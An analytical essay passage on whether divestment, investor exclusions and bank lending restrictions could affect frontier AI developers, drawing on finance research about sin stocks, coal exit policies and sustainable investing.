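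*The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) examines how markets reacted to the campaign against apartheid South Africa, both when legislators or shareholders put pressure on companies and when companies announced that they were leaving the country. Neither kind of news had much visible effect on the value of banks and other companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets.

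Teoh and colleagues attribute this to how little business the companies did in South Africa. Such a company could leave without losing much. Anthropic can't stop training frontier models without giving up its main business, so it would probably resist much stronger pressure. The study measured share prices, so it does not show whether the campaign helped bring about political sanctions.

Tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies are a closer parallel, because investors object to their main product. In *The Price of Sin* (2009), Hong and Kacperczyk found that pension funds and similar institutions held less of these companies than of comparable ones. Between 1965 and 2006, these companies' shares returned roughly 3 percentage points a year more than comparable shares. A higher return for shareholders can mean a higher cost of capital for the company, so this looks like a much larger effect than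 the one Berk and van Binsbergen found.

Exclusions probably explain only part of the extra return. If the shunned companies made up 2 percent of the market and the part of their returns unrelated to the wider market had a standard deviation of 15 percent, the formula would produce a 3-point rise only if about 96 percent of investors excluded them. Hong and Kacperczyk also point to the risk of lawsuits, for which shareholders want compensation. Later researchers have attributed much of the extra return to the companies' high profitability. An AI company facing large legal claims might have to offer investors a higher return even if no one excluded it.

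#### When dearer money makes conduct worse

A higher cost of capital doesn't necessarily improve a company's conduct. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, measured how companies' environmental impact changes when their financing costs change. Polluting companies became significantly dirtier when financing became more expensive. Cheaper financing made almost no difference to companies that were already clean. One likely reason is that a company short of cash puts off investments that take years to pay back, including cleaner equipment, and keeps running its existing equipment.

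A frontier AI company could react similarly. If it had to raise revenue quickly, it might release a model after two weeks of testing instead of two months, or move researchers from safety to products. An investor who wants more testing therefore cannot assume that restricting funding will help. An investor who wants less training might still favour restricting it, because computing for large training runs is among a developer's biggest costs and is hard to pay for without new money.

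Two further studies have different findings on whether owners can improve a company's conduct by keeping its shares. *Influence without Activism* reports that companies cut their emissions when environmentally oriented public pension funds owned more of them, but did not react when other funds' holdings changed. The green funds' ownership was not linked to more shareholder proposals or votes against directors, so managers may have been responding to what they thought their owners wanted. Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2023) found that socially responsible funds picked companies that already behaved better but did not significantly change their conduct. So a pension fund cannot count on influencing Alphabet by keeping its shares.

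### Why lenders may have more influence

When a pension fund sells shares in a listed company, another investor buys them within seconds, and the company keeps the money it raised by issuing them. But if a bank declines to renew a loan, the company has to repay it and find the money elsewhere. A new lender may know little about the business and take months to examine it, and only a few institutions may be able to lend the amount required.

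*Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) studied banks around the world that had promised to reduce or stop financing coal, and scored how strict each bank's policy was. These banks had previously provided 60 percent of the coal industry's debt.

To check that the banks were lending less, Green and Vallee compared banks' lending to the same company in the same year. Banks with strict policies lent significantly less than banks with weak policies or none. A general fall in the company's demand for loans cannot explain the difference, because it would have affected all of its banks.

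Green and Vallee then asked whether coal companies found the money elsewhere. They used each company's earlier banking relationships to measure its exposure to the new policies, because coal companies tend to borrow repeatedly from the same banks. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced a company's yearly debt issuance by 20 percent. Small companies, mining companies and those with little business besides coal were affected most. There was little sign that other banks or shareholders made up the difference.

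The policies also appear to have affected power plants. Plants whose owners were more exposed to the policies were more likely to close in the years after the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Green and Vallee estimated in a draft that the policies had prevented about one gigaton of greenhouse gas emissions by 2021, but the journal version, *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, lowered this to 0.62 gigatons. The causal claim holds only if the exposed companies were not already going to shrink for some other reason. Green and Vallee found no earlier downward trend in those companies' borrowing, which makes the claim more credible but doesn't prove it.

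This result does not necessarily contradict Hartzmark and Shue's. A coal company that has to pay a little more to borrow may postpone buying a filter, whereas one that can't borrow at all may have to close the plant.

Other lending restrictions have failed, according to studies that Green and Vallee cite. Banks that promised not to finance mountaintop coal mining seem not to have done so, and the mining companies therefore lost nothing. In Operation Choke Point, the US Justice Department pressed banks to drop certain kinds of customer, but only a few banks were involved, so the affected borrowers fully replaced their lenders. An exit policy therefore needs lenders that comply with it, and enough of them that borrowers can't go elsewhere.

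Coal companies also depended on loans in a way that most frontier AI developers do not. Suppose a developer wants to borrow $100 billion in a year to build data centres, and exit policies cut the amount it can borrow by 20 percent. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in December, it could replace the missing $20 billion by selling about 1.6 percent of the company, and could still build the data centres. If investors lost confidence in AI and the valuation fell to $100 billion, the company would have to sell about a sixth of itself to raise the same amount, and a lending restriction would matter far more.

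### Which stage of funding is most exposed

An exclusion leaves a funding round short only if the remaining investors offer less than the company wants to raise. If investors initially offer *D* times that amount, those who leave must account for more than 1 − 1/*D* of the offers to cause a shortfall. Orders for Anthropic's listing were nearly seven times the shares available, so shares would have gone unsold only if investors behind more than about 86 percent of the orders had stayed away. The true threshold was probably lower, because investors often order more shares than they expect to receive.

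Late private rounds had much less spare demand. On PitchBook's figures for AI startups in early 2026, funding would have fallen short if investors providing more than a tenth of the money had withdrawn. Even then, a company could attract other investors by offering a lower price.

| Stage | Who could be excluded from supplying money | How easily others could replace it | What an exclusion might achieve |
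|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Limited partners in early venture funds | Hard for an unknown team, easy for a famous one | Stop or delay a weak newcomer |
| Late private round | Pension, endowment and sovereign funds | Depends on demand for that round | Win conditions if a large investor is hard to replace |
| Listing | Managers of shares and index funds | Easily when demand is high | A slightly lower price |
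| Data-centre debt | Bond managers, insurers and private lenders | Harder for a large loan with few lenders | Delay construction or raise its cost |

A seed-stage company often depends on one or two investors, and other investors may see it as a bad sign if someone who knows the founders refuses to invest. Withholding a small sum can therefore have a large effect. But very few startups go on to train frontier models, and nobody can reliably identify them in advance. A pension fund that wanted to avoid the next OpenAI would have to exclude many harmless companies. Successful exclusions could also reduce competition for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic without making any of them more careful.

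A late private round gives a large asset owner its best opportunity to bargain. The company receives the money directly, the investors negotiate terms, and there are few enough of them that the company would notice one refusal. Suppose a developer seeks $20 billion and has promises for $15 billion. A sovereign fund could offer the other $5 billion on condition that an outside auditor can inspect the developer's safety tests, and the developer might agree. The same fund would have little bargaining power if other investors were already offering $30 billion.

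Exclusion from a listing mainly affects the share price. If Anthropic had sold its shares for 1.5 percent less, it would have raised about $1.8 billion less out of roughly $120 billion. A lower share price can also hurt the company later, because employees paid partly in shares will want more of them.

Data-centre debt most resembles the loans that Green and Vallee studied. The buildings and chips are expensive, take a long time to pay for themselves and are often financed with debt. A pension fund may lend this money without having chosen to invest in AI, for example through a mandate for loans secured on commercial property. If it wants to stop, its guidelines have to exclude loans on buildings that frontier AI companies rent.

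But most lenders are not leaving AI, unlike the banks that were leaving coal, and chip suppliers and large technology companies also provide finance. If a data centre's tenant fails, the lender can find another tenant or sell the building, which makes the loan safer and attracts other lenders to replace any that withdraw. A restriction on this debt would probably have to cover several of the largest lenders to change how much gets built.

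#### Companies that pay for themselves

Exclusions put little financial pressure on Google or Meta, which can pay for their models from advertising revenue. Green and Vallee point out that exit policies have little effect on companies that can finance themselves from past profits. An exclusion that mostly hurts companies dependent on outside money could therefore shift frontier AI development towards Google and Meta.

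#### Money from other states

Sovereign funds such as GIC and MGX, which already back frontier AI companies, could replace much of the money pension funds withheld. They have no duties to American or British pension members. A government may also accept a lower return to get access to the technology or a place in the supply chain. Sovereign investment would therefore offset some of the rise in the cost of capital that the formula predicts.

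A change of shareholders could also affect who questions the company. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that an investor who sells for social reasons is likely to be replaced by one who cares less about them. Green and Vallee cite a study in which companies under investor pressure sold polluting plants, and the plants polluted just as much under their new owners. If a pension fund that asks about safety tests sells its stake to a sovereign fund that does not, the company may face less scrutiny.

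### Whether small investors matter

People worried about AI risk have argued online about whether to sell their index funds. Opponents of selling say that one person's sale can't noticeably move a share price, and that profit-seeking traders would quickly undo any effect. They also say that the gains from an ordinary index fund can pay for donations or free up time to work on AI safety, and that this does more good than selling.

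Those who favour selling reply that many small holdings add up, since large technology companies make up so much of the index. They also argue that a less profitable and less popular industry is easier to regulate, and that someone who publicly calls AI a threat to humanity looks inconsistent if they invest in it. They think an investor's example matters most when the investor is well known.

Even a large group of small investors would barely affect the price by selling. If one million people with $10,000 each in S&P 500 funds switched to a fund without Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, they would sell about $1.6 billion of those companies' shares. Their combined $10 billion is about 0.04 percent of the $24 trillion tied to the index. Under the earlier assumption of a 15 percent standard deviation for the four companies, their cost of capital would rise by less than 0.001 percentage points.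 The estimate would be smaller still if the $10 billion were compared with all investors' wealth. If selling is worthwhile for small investors, it must be for its political effect or as a matter of conscience.

The two sides also disagree about how one investment in an AI company affects others. Sceptics say it reduces what the company raises from other investors, while their opponents say it encourages them to invest. Each can be right at a different stage of funding. In an oversubscribed listing, one buyer takes another's place. In an early private round, a respected investor can persuade others to join, and its refusal can put them off. Hardly any small investors take part in such rounds, though some belong to pension schemes that do.

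Some participants also worry that a person whose savings depend on AI shares might find it harder to support a pause in development. Sceptics answer that holding fewer AI shares, or owning something that would gain if those shares crashed, would reduce this conflict of interest without a complete exclusion. Pension trustees who judge an AI company's safety while holding a large stake in it could have the same conflict.

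### Rewarding companies that disclose more

Investors can also give companies a financial reason to be safer without excluding any of them. Tomei, Jain and Franklin argue in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) that insurers, auditors, large customers and investors can reward careful developers if they have comparable information about each company. They want AI companies to report standard measures, such as how much computing they use each quarter for training and for safety work, and what they found when they tried to make their models misbehave.

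They value an investment as its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty:

risk-adjusted value = expected return − (dislike of risk × standard deviation)

Suppose an investor expects a stake in an AI company to return $12 billion, with a standard deviation of $10 billion, and subtracts 0.3 times the standard deviation to account for uncertainty. The stake is then worth $9 billion to them. If an audit cuts the standard deviation to $6 billion, the value rises to $10.2 billion. The company could then sell the stake for more, so it has a reason to pay for the audit.

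This works for risks that investors would bear themselves. An audit showing that a model was safe for shareholders but dangerous to the public could also raise the price, because the formula leaves out harm to others unless someone adds it. Tomei and colleagues also note that investors tend to underestimate risk during periods of excitement about AI.

Their main historical example is BP's 2010 oil spill, after which the company lost 55 percent of its market value. They credit investors with pressing BP to disclose more and improve its safety procedures. But this pressure came after the disaster, so the case is evidence that investors can react to a proven danger but not that they will detect one in time.

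Tomei and colleagues estimate that if 1 percent of the money managed by hedge funds, private equity firms, sovereign funds and American pension funds were used to encourage responsible AI, the total would be about $330 billion. They contrast this with the $46 million that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023, but acknowledge that the two sums aren't comparable. Investors would expect the $330 billion back with a profit, and companies could spend most of it on ordinary products.

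Large investors' demands are likely to spread through fund managers to the companies they invest in. If a pension fund requires standard safety information from its private equity managers, the managers have to ask the companies for it, and a company that has prepared the report once can give it to every investor. This can work even if the pension fund owns little of any one company. However, a developer with more offers of money than it can use may refuse to provide the information.
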